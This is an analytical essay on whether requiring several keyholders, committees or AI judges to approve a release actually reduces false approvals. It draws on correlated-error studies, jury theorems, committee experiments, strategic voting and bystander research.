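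Second readers were more likely to agree with a recall when they could see the first reader's decision. At a woman's first screening, they agreed with 74.7% of recalls when they could see it and 69.8% when they could not. Hiding the decision made no clear difference to the number of cancers found, and the screening centres may have differed in other ways. Most of the agreement probably reflects real signs of disease that both readers could see, so these figures are of little use for estimating ρ.

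Cooper and colleagues also cite a study of the Dutch programme, where no third reader settled disagreements. Screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader was blind to the first decision and 76% otherwise, but blind reading also led to more biopsies of women without cancer. This matches the formulas, in which lower correlation means fewer missed cancers and more false alarms.

An AI system might make different mistakes than a second radiologist would. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites evidence that one program correctly classifies about half of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings after the readers saw nothing wrong. The paper also describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI acted as a third reader and the radiologists could not see its results. A high AI score sent a scan to the radiologists' joint meeting even if neither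 had marked it, and three readers did better than two.

The largest gain in a randomised trial came from a design in which an AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and also helped them find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on 105,934 women in Sweden. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, with the same rate of false alarms. The trial is good evidence that a second human reader is not always necessary, but weaker evidence about correlation, because the radiologists used the AI's output rather than judging independently.

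Results also vary widely between places. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 studies and concluded that AI is useful as a second reader or for sorting scans, but that each programme should test it locally first.

### Language models that judge each other

Language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with N-version programming again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Researchers also routinely use one model to grade another's answers. Both practices work better if the models make different mistakes.

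In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

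Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would probably cluster on them too. The measure also differs from ρ, which concerns how often both models are wrong in the first place. More worryingly, accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the second model from another supplier may therefore add less independence than a company expects.

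Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer itself, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was mistaken. An AI reviewer that signs off on another model's work could make both errors.

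Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, with stronger dependence among the most accurate ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions each labelled by 100 people. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the panel did not perform meaningfully better than its best member.

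Using a different kind of system for the second approval may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models" that also grade work against written criteria. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. This might have been due to similar training, unclear criteria or disagreement among the human graders, but there was not enough data to tell which.

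None of these studies tested a frontier model as a keyholder for a release, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from conducting a safety review. The studies still undermine the assumption that when several models approve the same work, their opinions are independent.

### Lowering the correlation

If two keyholders read the same report, anything missing from it can mislead both of them. The 27 programs in the software experiment were all based on one specification, so an error in it would probably have spread to many of them. Knight and Leveson describe another project in which engineers wrote two specifications and compared them before anyone wrote the programs. An AI company could do something similar by letting the head of safety commission tests that the release team neither designs nor runs. This is probably the most useful change, since even two careful and honest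 people cannot notice a danger that is absent from all their evidence.

Keyholders can also write down a first judgment before they hear anyone else's, a precaution that Schikora's bribery experiment supports. This takes little effort, and the English mammogram records suggest it has a modest effect. The rule has to be easy to follow, though. The Sydney hospital had a detailed policy on independent checks, but its nurses almost never carried one out.

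Different training helps only if it leads to different mistakes, and a less accurate reviewer can sometimes be the better second keyholder. Suppose the first keyholder wrongly approves 10% of bad proposals. Adding a second with the same error rate, and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, would reduce this to 6.4%. Adding one who wrongly approves 20%, but with a correlation of only 0.1, would reduce it to 3.2%. If the same error rates and correlations apply to refusing good proposals, however, the pair with the less accurate reviewer would wrongly refuse about 27% of them, compared with 14% for the other pair.

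A company can measure how often its approvers make the same mistakes instead of guessing from their job titles. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. A company could test people the same way on old or invented cases. If two keyholders each wrongly approve 10 of 100 bad proposals, chance alone would lead them both to approve about one of the same proposals. If they both approve five or six, that suggests their errors have a correlation of about 0.5.

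Such tests cannot settle the question for very rare disasters. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures when the required reliability is extremely high. A company that needs a false approval rate of one in a million would need far more test cases than it could write.

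If both keyholders gain from a launch, or answer to a superior who wants it, they may make the same mistake even when they are well informed. The shared incentive raises each keyholder's false approval rate and the correlation between their errors. Paying one of them the same whether or not the model launches would address both problems, but would probably also lead to more refusals, including of good models.

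## Committees compared with single decision-makers

A committee can hold a single key, as a board does when its members discuss a risk report and then vote on it. Whether a committee should hold a key is a separate question from how many keys there should be, and the main argument for committees supports majority voting rather than unanimity.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published that argument in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, the members' errors are independent, and the majority decides. Condorcet's jury theorem states that a larger group is then more likely to be right than a smaller one, and that the chance of a correct decision approaches 100% as the group grows. (The group needs an odd number of members to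 avoid ties.)

If three committee members judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such members, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

The theorem assumes that each member is right more often than wrong. If each of the three members is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Differences in skill matter too. If one member is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right about 79% of the time, so the group would do better to let its best member decide, if it knew who that was.

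Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, they can still make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. Adding members, like adding keyholders, cannot correct a mistake that the evidence leads most of them to make.

Under unanimity, the three members from the first example would approve 34.3% of good proposals and refuse 97.3% of bad ones. If half of all proposals were good, the group would be right about 66% of the time, which is worse than one member deciding alone. In *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules*, Fey (2001) proved more generally that, in a large enough group, the theorem holds if the members' average chance of being right exceeds the share of votes required, and fails if it falls below that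 share. A two-thirds rule therefore needs members who are right more than two-thirds of the time on average. Unanimity requires 100% of the votes, so no group can meet the condition.

Fey treats a failure to agree and a wrong choice as equally bad. Under a joint-approval rule, a failure to agree usually means a refusal, which may do much less harm than a false approval. The case for unanimity has to rest on that difference in harm, because Condorcet's theorem doesn't support unanimity.

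### Experiments with interest rates

Central banks allow committees to be compared with individuals, since some have switched from one to the other. In Britain, for example, a single minister set interest rates until 1997, when a committee took over. But nobody can rerun a country's economy with a different decision-maker, so economists have run laboratory experiments.

Alan Blinder's time as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve Board left him with the impression that committees were slow to change course. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested this by having Princeton students play two games, both alone and in groups of five. In the first, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that began half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the players had to say which. They earned 60 points for the right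 colour and lost a point for each draw they waited after the change.

In the second game, the students ran a simulated economy for 20 quarters. They set the interest rate and tried to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. At a random moment, government spending rose or fell permanently, and they had to notice and respond. Random noise made the change harder to spot.

Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar game with students at the London School of Economics, who formed 34 committees of five. Each member entered an interest rate on a separate computer and the program used the middle one, so the committees did not have to reach a consensus. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated their own interest-rate game at Berkeley with groups of four and eight.

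| Experiment | Students | Average score alone | Average score in groups | Did groups wait for more data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinder and Morgan, urn | 100 | 83.7 | 86.8 | No clear difference |
| Blinder and Morgan, interest rates | 100 | 85.3 | 88.3 | No clear difference |
| Lombardelli and colleagues | 170 | 41 | 68 | Not reported |
| Blinder and Morgan, Berkeley | 252 | 81.1 | 86.6 | No clear difference |

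Groups did better every time. The gap looks much larger in London partly because the scoring there took off four times as many points for each percentage point of error, and partly because the average for individuals includes their first, clumsy attempts. When the students played alone again after the committee rounds, they averaged 51, well below the committees' 68.

The London committees beat their typical member partly because the middle vote cancelled out the worst players, some of whom had scored far below zero on their own. This effect was too small to explain the whole gain, so members also seem to have learned from seeing each other's votes. The committees did not clearly beat their best member. At Berkeley, weaker players gained the most from joining a group, and groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four.

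In the urn game, students playing alone named the wrong colour 15.7% of the time, and groups of five did so 10.7% of the time. If five such students had voted with independent errors, the majority would have been wrong only about 3% of the time. The groups probably fell short of this largely because all five members watched the same draws, so an unlucky run could mislead them all.

Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much data people wanted before they acted, and had no doubt that groups in the urn game took longer by the clock. The amount of data matters more for a central bank, which waits months for new figures. But when executives already have all the test results and must decide whether to withdraw a dangerous product, the delay comes from the hours they spend in the meeting.

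Blinder and Morgan also had each group play under both majority rule and unanimity, and found almost no difference. In the interest-rate game, groups scored an average of 88.0 under majority rule and 88.6 under unanimity. Once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always agreed right away, and one group unanimously chose to decide by majority vote. This is weak evidence that a veto is harmless, because the members all earned the same score and had to choose something, which gave them little reason to hold out. The experiment does show how easily a unanimity rule can turn into majority rule when people decide in the same room.

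### What discussion can spoil

Talking should help most when each person knows something the others do not. Stasser and Titus tested this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), in which students read about candidates in an imaginary election and then met to choose one. In some groups, each member received only part of the information, which made the best candidate look worse than a rival. Psychologists call this a hidden profile because members can find the right answer only by combining what they know.

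In a simplified version, three members choose between two candidates, A and B. All three know the same three points in favour of B. They also share one point in favour of A, and each knows one more that the others don't. Each member therefore knows three points for B and two for A, while the group as a whole knows three for B and four for A.

Groups chose the better candidate 83% of the time when every member had all the information, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When the information was scattered among members, groups tended to choose the candidate favoured by the information they all had, much as the members would have done alone.

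Facts that everyone knows come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of three people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three has about a 66% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Stasser and Titus also argue that people bring up information that supports the choice they already prefer. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that members may have too much to remember, and tend to recall whatever favours their first impression.

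The facts that groups neglect are often the ones that matter to the decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on information everyone had, but only the amount they discussed of the information that only some members had affected the quality of their decisions.

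Hidden profiles are also a problem for separate keyholders. Suppose three executives have all read the same reassuring safety report, and each has also heard about a different worrying incident. If each thinks a single incident is not enough to stop a release, all three will approve it, even though none of them copied anyone. A meeting could bring the three incidents together, but only if each executive mentions theirs.

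Discussion can also push people further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. In experiments by James Stoner in 1961, people first judged alone how much risk someone in an imaginary situation should take, then discussed it and agreed on an answer. The groups tended to accept more risk than their members had on average, which Stoner called a "risky shift". Lombardelli and colleagues describe two explanations from this research. Members of a group that leans one way hear more arguments for that side. People also like to compare well with their peers, and may take a stronger position to do so.

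### Whether groups are more cautious

If groups exaggerate whatever their members already favour, they will be cautious only when their members are. A meeting may make a worried safety team more worried and an eager product team more eager to launch.

The interest-rate experiments give mixed results. In London, 92% of individuals varied interest rates more than a benchmark policy rule would have, compared with only 9% of committees. The committees' steadiness may reflect skill rather than caution, because sharp changes made the simulated economy harder to control and committees may have learned this faster. The voting method probably contributed too, since the median of five votes varies less than one person's vote.

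In the American experiments, by contrast, groups acted on no more data than individuals did. At Berkeley, however, groups of eight changed rates about 0.27 fewer times per game than groups of four, compared with an average of about 2.25 changes. Sibert, in *Central Banking by Committee*, reviewed research on committee size and polarisation and suggested that the ideal monetary policy committee may not have many more than five members.

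None of this makes a committee reliably cautious. An organisation that wants caution should build it into the approval threshold and the default outcome rather than rely on the group's temperament.

### Judging together or separately

Committee members who talk before deciding can pool their information, but they are more likely to repeat each other's mistakes than keyholders who judge separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that discussion usually improves each member's judgment but makes the members' judgments more alike.

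This exchange can lead a pair of keyholders to approve more bad proposals even if it makes each of them much more accurate. Suppose that, working separately, each approves 20% of bad proposals and refuses 20% of good ones, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors. Suppose also that discussion would halve both error rates but raise the correlation to 0.8. By the formulas for correlated errors, discussion would raise the share of bad proposals the pair approves from 5.6% to 8.2%, and lower the share of good proposals they refuse from 34% to about 12%. Whether they should talk depends on which mistake does more harm, and on whether discussion really improves their judgment that much.

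Written first judgments can give an organisation some of the benefits of both committees and single decision-makers, if they also record what each person knows. Each keyholder would receive the full evidence, then write down a provisional decision, the reasons for it, and any relevant facts the others may not know. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* summarises a 2004 research review, which found that people who tried to recall relevant information before a meeting were more likely to mention facts only they knew. Groups whose members disagreed also shared more of these facts.

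If committee members announce their decisions at the start of a meeting, they may spend the rest of it defending them, and research on hidden profiles suggests that they will mainly raise facts that support those decisions. It seems better to keep provisional decisions sealed until the group has gone through the facts. The chair can ask each person in turn what they know that is missing from the shared report.

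Members should also cast their final votes separately. While testing their game, Lombardelli and colleagues noticed that when a committee gathered around one computer, its decisions leaned towards the views of the person typing in the votes. They therefore kept members at their own machines, even in the rounds that allowed discussion.

Committees may not always need to talk. In the London experiment, committees that could discuss their decisions averaged 67 and those that could not averaged 69, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Members of the silent committees still exchanged information, because they saw each other's votes, without names, after every move and could adjust their next vote. This worked in a game where everyone had the same data and quickly saw the results. Votes alone would be much less useful to keyholders who each know different things, since they could not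 learn from a colleague's bare "no" about the incident behind it.

An organisation must also decide which vote counts when a member's first and final votes differ. If only the final votes count, members can use what they have learned, but they can also give in to pressure, as the honest officials often did in Schikora's bribery experiment. If the first votes are binding, the discussion cannot affect the decision. A reasonable compromise is to let members change their votes but require anyone who withdraws a refusal to write down which fact or argument answered their objection, because a member who cannot name one has probably changed their vote only because they were outnumbered.

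## Strategic voting when approval must be unanimous

The error rates given so far depend on keyholders judging a proposal the same way whether or not others must also approve it. But a keyholder who thinks hard about a unanimity rule may sign a proposal despite her own evidence against it, because everyone else's approval would be evidence for it.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that this reasoning can lead unanimous juries to convict more innocent people than juries that decide by majority. The same argument applies to joint approval if a vote to convict is treated as a vote to approve. A guilty defendant then corresponds to a good proposal, an innocent defendant to a bad proposal, and a wrongful conviction to a false approval.

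### Why a keyholder might vote against her own evidence

In the model, a proposal is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Each keyholder privately receives a favourable or unfavourable signal, such as the result of a test she ran herself. Each signal is right with a known probability above one half, and the signals are independent given whether the proposal is good or bad.

The keyholders all want the proposal to go ahead if they are sure enough that it is good, and they agree on how sure they need to be. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this level of certainty the threshold of reasonable doubt. A threshold of 90% means that a false approval does nine times as much harm as a false refusal. The keyholders vote without talking to each other, and the proposal goes ahead only if all of them approve.

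A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the result, given how the others voted. Under unanimity, a keyholder's vote is pivotal only when everyone else has approved, because a single refusal defeats the proposal. She can therefore vote as if all the others had approved.

If the other voters follow their signals, their unanimous approval means that all their signals were favourable, which may outweigh one voter's unfavourable signal. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen describes a juror in this position as in effect delegating the decision to the group. But the other jurors may be doing the same.

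### A worked case

Suppose signals are right 80% of the time, half of all proposals are good, and keyholders must be 90% sure to approve. A favourable signal multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), and an unfavourable signal divides them by four. With *n* keyholders, a pivotal keyholder with an unfavourable signal can infer that the other *n* − 1 signals are favourable. The odds that the proposal is good are then 4^(*n*−2) to 1, and she needs odds of 9 to 1 to be 90% sure.

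With two keyholders, the odds are 1 to 1, and with three they are 4 to 1. She refuses in both cases. With four, the odds are 16 to 1, which makes her about 94% sure, so she approves despite her own evidence. Honest voting, in which people follow their signals, is stable for two or three keyholders but not for four or more.

It does not follow that everyone on a longer list approves everything. If they did, the other approvals would carry no information, and a keyholder with an unfavourable signal should refuse after all. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, keyholders with favourable signals always approve, and those with unfavourable signals approve with some probability *s*. Each keyholder then approves a good proposal with probability 0.8 + 0.2*s* and a bad one with probability 0.2 + 0.8*s*. The value of *s* has to leave a pivotal keyholder with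 an unfavourable signal exactly 90% sure:

¼ × [(0.8 + 0.2*s*) / (0.2 + 0.8*s*)]^(*n*−1) = 9.

For four keyholders, *s* is about 6%. For twelve, it is about 58%, so more than half of the unfavourable signals never show up as refusals. The error rates are:

| Keyholders | Bad proposals that pass, honest voting | Good proposals that fail, honest voting | Bad proposals that pass, equilibrium | Good proposals that fail, equilibrium |
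|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 36% | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 49% | 0.8% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 59% | 0.36% | 57% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 0.46% | 59% |
| 12 | almost 0 | 93% | 0.69% | 65% |
| No limit | 0 | 100% | 0.84% | 70% |

Each extra signature would make false approvals rarer if signers voted honestly, but in equilibrium the false-approval rate falls only up to the fourth signature and then rises. As the number of signers grows, the rate approaches 36^(−4/3), or about 0.84%, where 36 is the required odds of 9 multiplied by the factor of 4 needed to cancel an unfavourable signal. An unlimited number of signers would therefore approve slightly more bad proposals than three signers do, and would also reject many more good ones.

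A majority rule does far better with the same twelve people. If seven approvals are enough, honest voting is stable, because a pivotal keyholder with an unfavourable signal knows of six favourable signals and six unfavourable ones. Under this rule, 0.39% of bad proposals pass and 1.9% of good ones fail. Both error rates are lower than under unanimity, which is the paradox Feddersen and Pesendorfer found.

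The problem does not arise under a two-key rule in this example, but it can in other cases. If 95% of proposals are good, the odds are 19 to 1 before anyone sees a signal. If one keyholder then gets an unfavourable signal and the other a favourable one, the two cancel out and the odds return to 19 to 1, which is enough to approve if the threshold is 90%. If a bad release could kill many people, the threshold should be much higher. At a threshold of 99%, the required odds are 99 to 1, and honest voting is again stable for two or three keyholders.

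### How far the result depends on the assumptions

*Unanimity under Ambiguity* (Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues, 2024) cites Andrew McLennan's proof that when voters share the same goal, the best strategy they could all adopt is also an equilibrium. The fault therefore lies with the voting rule, not the voters. In the worked example, twelve keyholders who voted honestly would refuse 93% of good proposals, and strategic voting lowers this to 65%. Telling them to ignore each other would make false approvals extremely rare, but they would refuse more good proposals than they consider acceptable.

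That proof requires voters to know the probability that a proposal is good. Fabrizi and colleagues studied voters who know only a range for this probability and choose the vote with the best worst-case result. In some of these cases, a different way of voting would reduce both kinds of error, but the voters would not stick to it. Reviewers of a new kind of technology may well know only a range too, since they have few earlier cases from which to estimate the probability.

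Real evidence is also rarely a plain yes or no. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) lets signals vary in strength, and each juror votes to convict if the evidence looks strong enough. Under every rule except unanimity, the chance of a mistake still goes to zero as the jury grows. In one of the paper's examples, neither error rate of a unanimous jury depends on its size, because jurors on a bigger jury convict on weaker evidence, which exactly offsets the extra votes needed to convict.

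Independence matters more for sign-off on AI models. Suppose three of the four keyholders in the worked case read the same test report. Their three approvals count as only one favourable signal, so the fourth keyholder faces odds of 1 to 1 instead of 16 to 1 and should refuse. Overlapping evidence makes a long list of signers less useful, but it also gives each signer less reason to defer to the others, provided she knows about the overlap. The worst case is a list of people who all relied on one report while each believes the others did their own checks.

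### What talking changes

Jurors talk before they vote, and an acquittal usually has to be unanimous too. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds each of these features to the model in turn. In both versions, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity leads to fewer trial errors than any other rule.

If the jurors disagree, the result is a mistrial and the defendant can be tried again, so a lone vote against conviction no longer sets a probably guilty person free. A juror's vote is also pivotal when everyone else wants to acquit, and a careless vote to convict would then prevent a justified acquittal. An organisation can partly reproduce this effect by sending a disputed proposal back for more tests. A keyholder who is 94% sure might sign if a refusal would end the project, but ask for another week of testing if it would not.

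Talking helps keyholders by letting them combine their signals before they vote. If they all have the same threshold, none gains by misleading the others. In the worked case, four keyholders who shared their signals would approve whenever at least three of the four were favourable. They would approve 2.7% of bad proposals, up from 0.36%, but their false refusals would fall from 57% to 18%. This is a clear improvement if a false approval counts as nine times as bad as a false refusal, but an organisation that wanted a second opinion only to prevent false approvals might be surprised to see them rise. In the same case, sharing would change nothing for two or three keyholders, because they would still approve only if every signal was favourable.

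With twelve keyholders, sharing improves both figures. Seven favourable signals would persuade all of them to approve, so they would make the same decisions as under the majority rule. In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) proved more generally that if voters can communicate in any way they like, every voting rule except unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible. The group can decide during the discussion and then all vote the same way, and nobody gains by voting differently, since one vote would not change the result.

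Unanimity allows only some of those outcomes, because a single member can still block the decision at the final vote. Gerardi and Yariv's result counts against unanimity if the aim is to allow as many outcomes as possible. For a dangerous decision, though, the excluded outcomes include approvals that one member would have wanted to stop, and the rule may exist to let that member stop them.

### Keyholders who want different things

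Keyholders may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, even when they know the same facts. Austen-Smith and Feddersen argue in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (2005) that, in that case, unanimity is uniquely bad at getting people to share what they know.

In their example, each of three jurors has one signal, which points to guilt or innocence. A cautious juror would convict only if all three signals pointed to guilt, while a less cautious one would convict if even one did. Before voting, they report their signals in a straw poll. Suppose a less cautious juror has a signal of innocence and her two cautious colleagues have signals of guilt. She wants a conviction, and she can get it by claiming that her signal also pointed to guilt.

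Under unanimity, this lie is safe because she can still vote to acquit if the other reports convince her that the defendant is innocent, and her vote alone is enough. Under majority rule, the lie can backfire. If her two colleagues are lenient jurors with signals of innocence, her false report would lead them to convict someone whom all three would have acquitted. When she does not know whether her colleagues are cautious or lenient, this risk can be enough to keep her honest. By Austen-Smith and Feddersen's formula, with signals that are right 80% of the time, everyone reports honestly under majority rule if the chance that any given juror is cautious is between about 36% and 64%.

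They also proved that under unanimity, all members can be expected to share their information fully only if they are known to agree on which evidence would justify approval. They conclude that making people declare their biases before a discussion can give them more reason to hide what they know. This is awkward because companies often want such declarations for other reasons, such as deciding who should be a keyholder.

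Even a rule with only two keys can fail if the people holding them have different aims. Suppose a chief executive would release a model that is at least 40% likely to be safe, while the head of safety wants to be 90% sure. Half of all models are safe, and each person has a private signal that is right 80% of the time. If the chief executive's signal is unfavourable, their vote matters only when the head of safety approves, which suggests that the other signal is favourable. The two signals then cancel out, leaving a 50% chance that the model is safe. This is above the chief executive's 40% threshold, so they sign whatever their own signal is.

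The head of safety can work this out, so she learns nothing from the chief executive's signature. Her own favourable signal makes her only 80% sure that a model is safe, which is too low for her to approve, so she refuses every release. Yet if both signals were favourable, the model would be 94% likely to be safe and both would want to release it. If she needed to be only 75% sure, she would approve whenever her own signal was favourable, and 20% of unsafe models would get through, the same share as if she decided alone.

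If the chief executive handed over the test results, the head of safety could approve when both signals were favourable, and only 4% of unsafe models would pass. A promise that the tests went well would not help, because the chief executive has a reason to make it either way. Austen-Smith and Feddersen assume that nobody can check what the others claim, and much of their case against unanimity depends on this. When people have to show their evidence, they can withhold bad results but cannot invent good ones. A keyholder who treats missing results as bad, and can block the release until they arrive, gives the others a strong reason to produce them.

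### What people do in experiments

Few people in a meeting calculate odds of 16 to 1. Feddersen told Kellogg Insight that the theory is an abstract model of people's incentives, not a description of how they actually reason. Laboratory experiments give some idea of how much strategic voting to expect.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested groups of three and six under majority rule and unanimity, with and without a straw poll. Each person's signal was right 70% of the time, and both kinds of error were equally costly. Under unanimity without a straw poll, people whose signal pointed to innocence still voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% of the time in groups of six. The theory of strategic voting predicts 31% and 65%.

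People therefore voted against their own evidence, and did so more often in larger groups, but the increase was much smaller than the theory predicts. If everyone with a signal of guilt votes to convict, the predicted behaviour would raise wrongful convictions from 14% in groups of three to 19% in groups of six, whereas the observed behaviour would lower them from about 17% to 7%. Larger unanimous groups may thus protect against false approvals better than the theory implies, because people don't vote strategically often enough to cancel the benefit of a larger group. They still protect less well than they would if everyone voted according to their own evidence, in which case wrongful convictions would occur less than 3% of the time in groups of three and almost never in groups of six.

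Gerardi and Yariv report that people tended to reveal their signals in straw polls, but less fully than Coughlan had predicted.

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members had either common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different results, in the directions the theory predicts. When people could talk, the differences shrank considerably and decisions improved under every rule. This is encouraging, because Austen-Smith and Feddersen's argument suggests that people will conceal a good deal when their interests conflict. But an executive whose career depends on a launch has much more to gain from misleading others than laboratory subjects have from misleading strangers.

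### When unanimity does reduce false approvals

Unanimity is simplest when keyholders see the same evidence and differ only in how cautious they are. A keyholder then learns nothing new about the proposal from the others' approvals, so she has no reason to vote against her own judgement. The proposal passes only if it satisfies the most cautious keyholder, so adding a more lenient one doesn't change the outcome. A company that wants fewer dangerous releases could therefore gain more from one very cautious keyholder than from several who share the chief executive's tolerance for risk.

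When keyholders hold different evidence, the number of required signers matters. An organisation can ask each keyholder whether they would still refuse over a bad result in their own area if they knew everyone else had signed. If the answer is no, that person's signature reveals little about the area they were supposed to check. This can happen even when every signer is diligent, so it is a different problem from signing without reading.

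In that situation, it is probably better to have fewer keyholders and more advisers. Specialists in biology, cybersecurity and other areas could each submit written findings, and two or three keyholders could read them all before deciding. The specialists would then have no vote to cast strategically, and the keyholders would see a bad result that an approval vote could have hidden. This does remove each specialist's veto. If one kind of danger is so serious that a single bad result should stop a release, the company can make that a fixed condition in the rule, which applies regardless of how anyone votes.

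It also helps if keyholders can postpone a decision. Most of the models above give each person a fixed amount of evidence, whereas real reviewers can order another test. Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, in *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, studied committees that can keep gathering information until enough members agree. In their model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and simple majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. A keyholder who doubts a proposal can hold out for better evidence, which is easier to defend to colleagues than an outright refusal. This works only if the organisation allows enough time, and announcing a launch date in advance leaves much less of it.

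## Diffusion of responsibility in sign-off chains

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's sense of duty when several people share a task. It makes the checks before an approval less thorough, because some signers don't look at the evidence and expect someone else on the list to do it. A keyholder who votes strategically, by contrast, has at least looked. A separate problem arises after a disaster, when no single signer seems to be to blame. Either problem can occur without the other. A company may know exactly who signed a form that nobody read, and investigators may be unsure whom to hold responsible even when all five signers read carefully.

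### Why people do less when others could act

The best-known experiment is Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students in New York sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about college life. One speaker, who was actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who thought nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four.

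If five listeners each had an independent 31% chance of acting, at least one would have gone for help about 84% of the time. For two listeners at 62%, the figure is about 86%, so the extra listeners added almost nothing to the victim's chances. This matters for joint approval because a single alert signer can also stop a bad proposal.

Later research is more encouraging. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer et al., 2011) combined many such studies and found that the presence of others discourages helping less when the emergency is dangerous. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander stepped in in about nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more bystanders were present. But the intercom experiment is probably a closer comparison to sign-off, because a signer alone with a long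 document, unlike a bystander in a street, can't see the danger or the other people involved.

Bystanders may also hold back because they are unsure whether anything is wrong. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) removed that doubt in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* by asking 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, to choose between saving a mouse and receiving €10 for having it gassed. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, without talking, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. In these groups, 58.6% took it, and no group saved its mice. People who thought their own choice was less likely to change the outcome were more likely to take the money.

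A second version, in which people could keep €10 or donate €15 to children with cancer, gave a similar result. When deciding alone, 39.7% of people kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups. The group figure rose by 12.5 points when people played again.

These experiments used the reverse of joint approval, since one person's consent was enough to kill the mice. A member could think that somebody else would take the money anyway. Joint approval removes that excuse because every signature is necessary. But a signer can still decide that her own choice hardly matters, because a careless approval does no harm if someone else catches the problem. Falk and colleagues did not test that case.

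### How a longer chain can catch less

Suppose a signer who reads the file notices a serious flaw 80% of the time, and one who doesn't read it notices nothing. Suppose the time and effort of reading are a burden to the signer equal to a quarter of the harm that reading could be expected to prevent if nobody else read. Reading is then worthwhile only if the chance that all the others miss the flaw is above 25%. In equilibrium, with two or more signers, that chance is exactly 25%, and each signer reads some of the time.

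With two signers, each misses the flaw 25% of the time, so both miss it about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). With three, any two must both miss it 25% of the time, so each misses it 50% of the time and all three miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5³). With *n* signers, each misses it with probability 0.25^(1/(*n*−1)).

| Signers | Chance that each reads the file | Flaws the chain misses | Flaws missed if everyone read |
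|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 94% | 6.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 63% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 37% | 17.7% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 18% | 21.4% | almost 0 |

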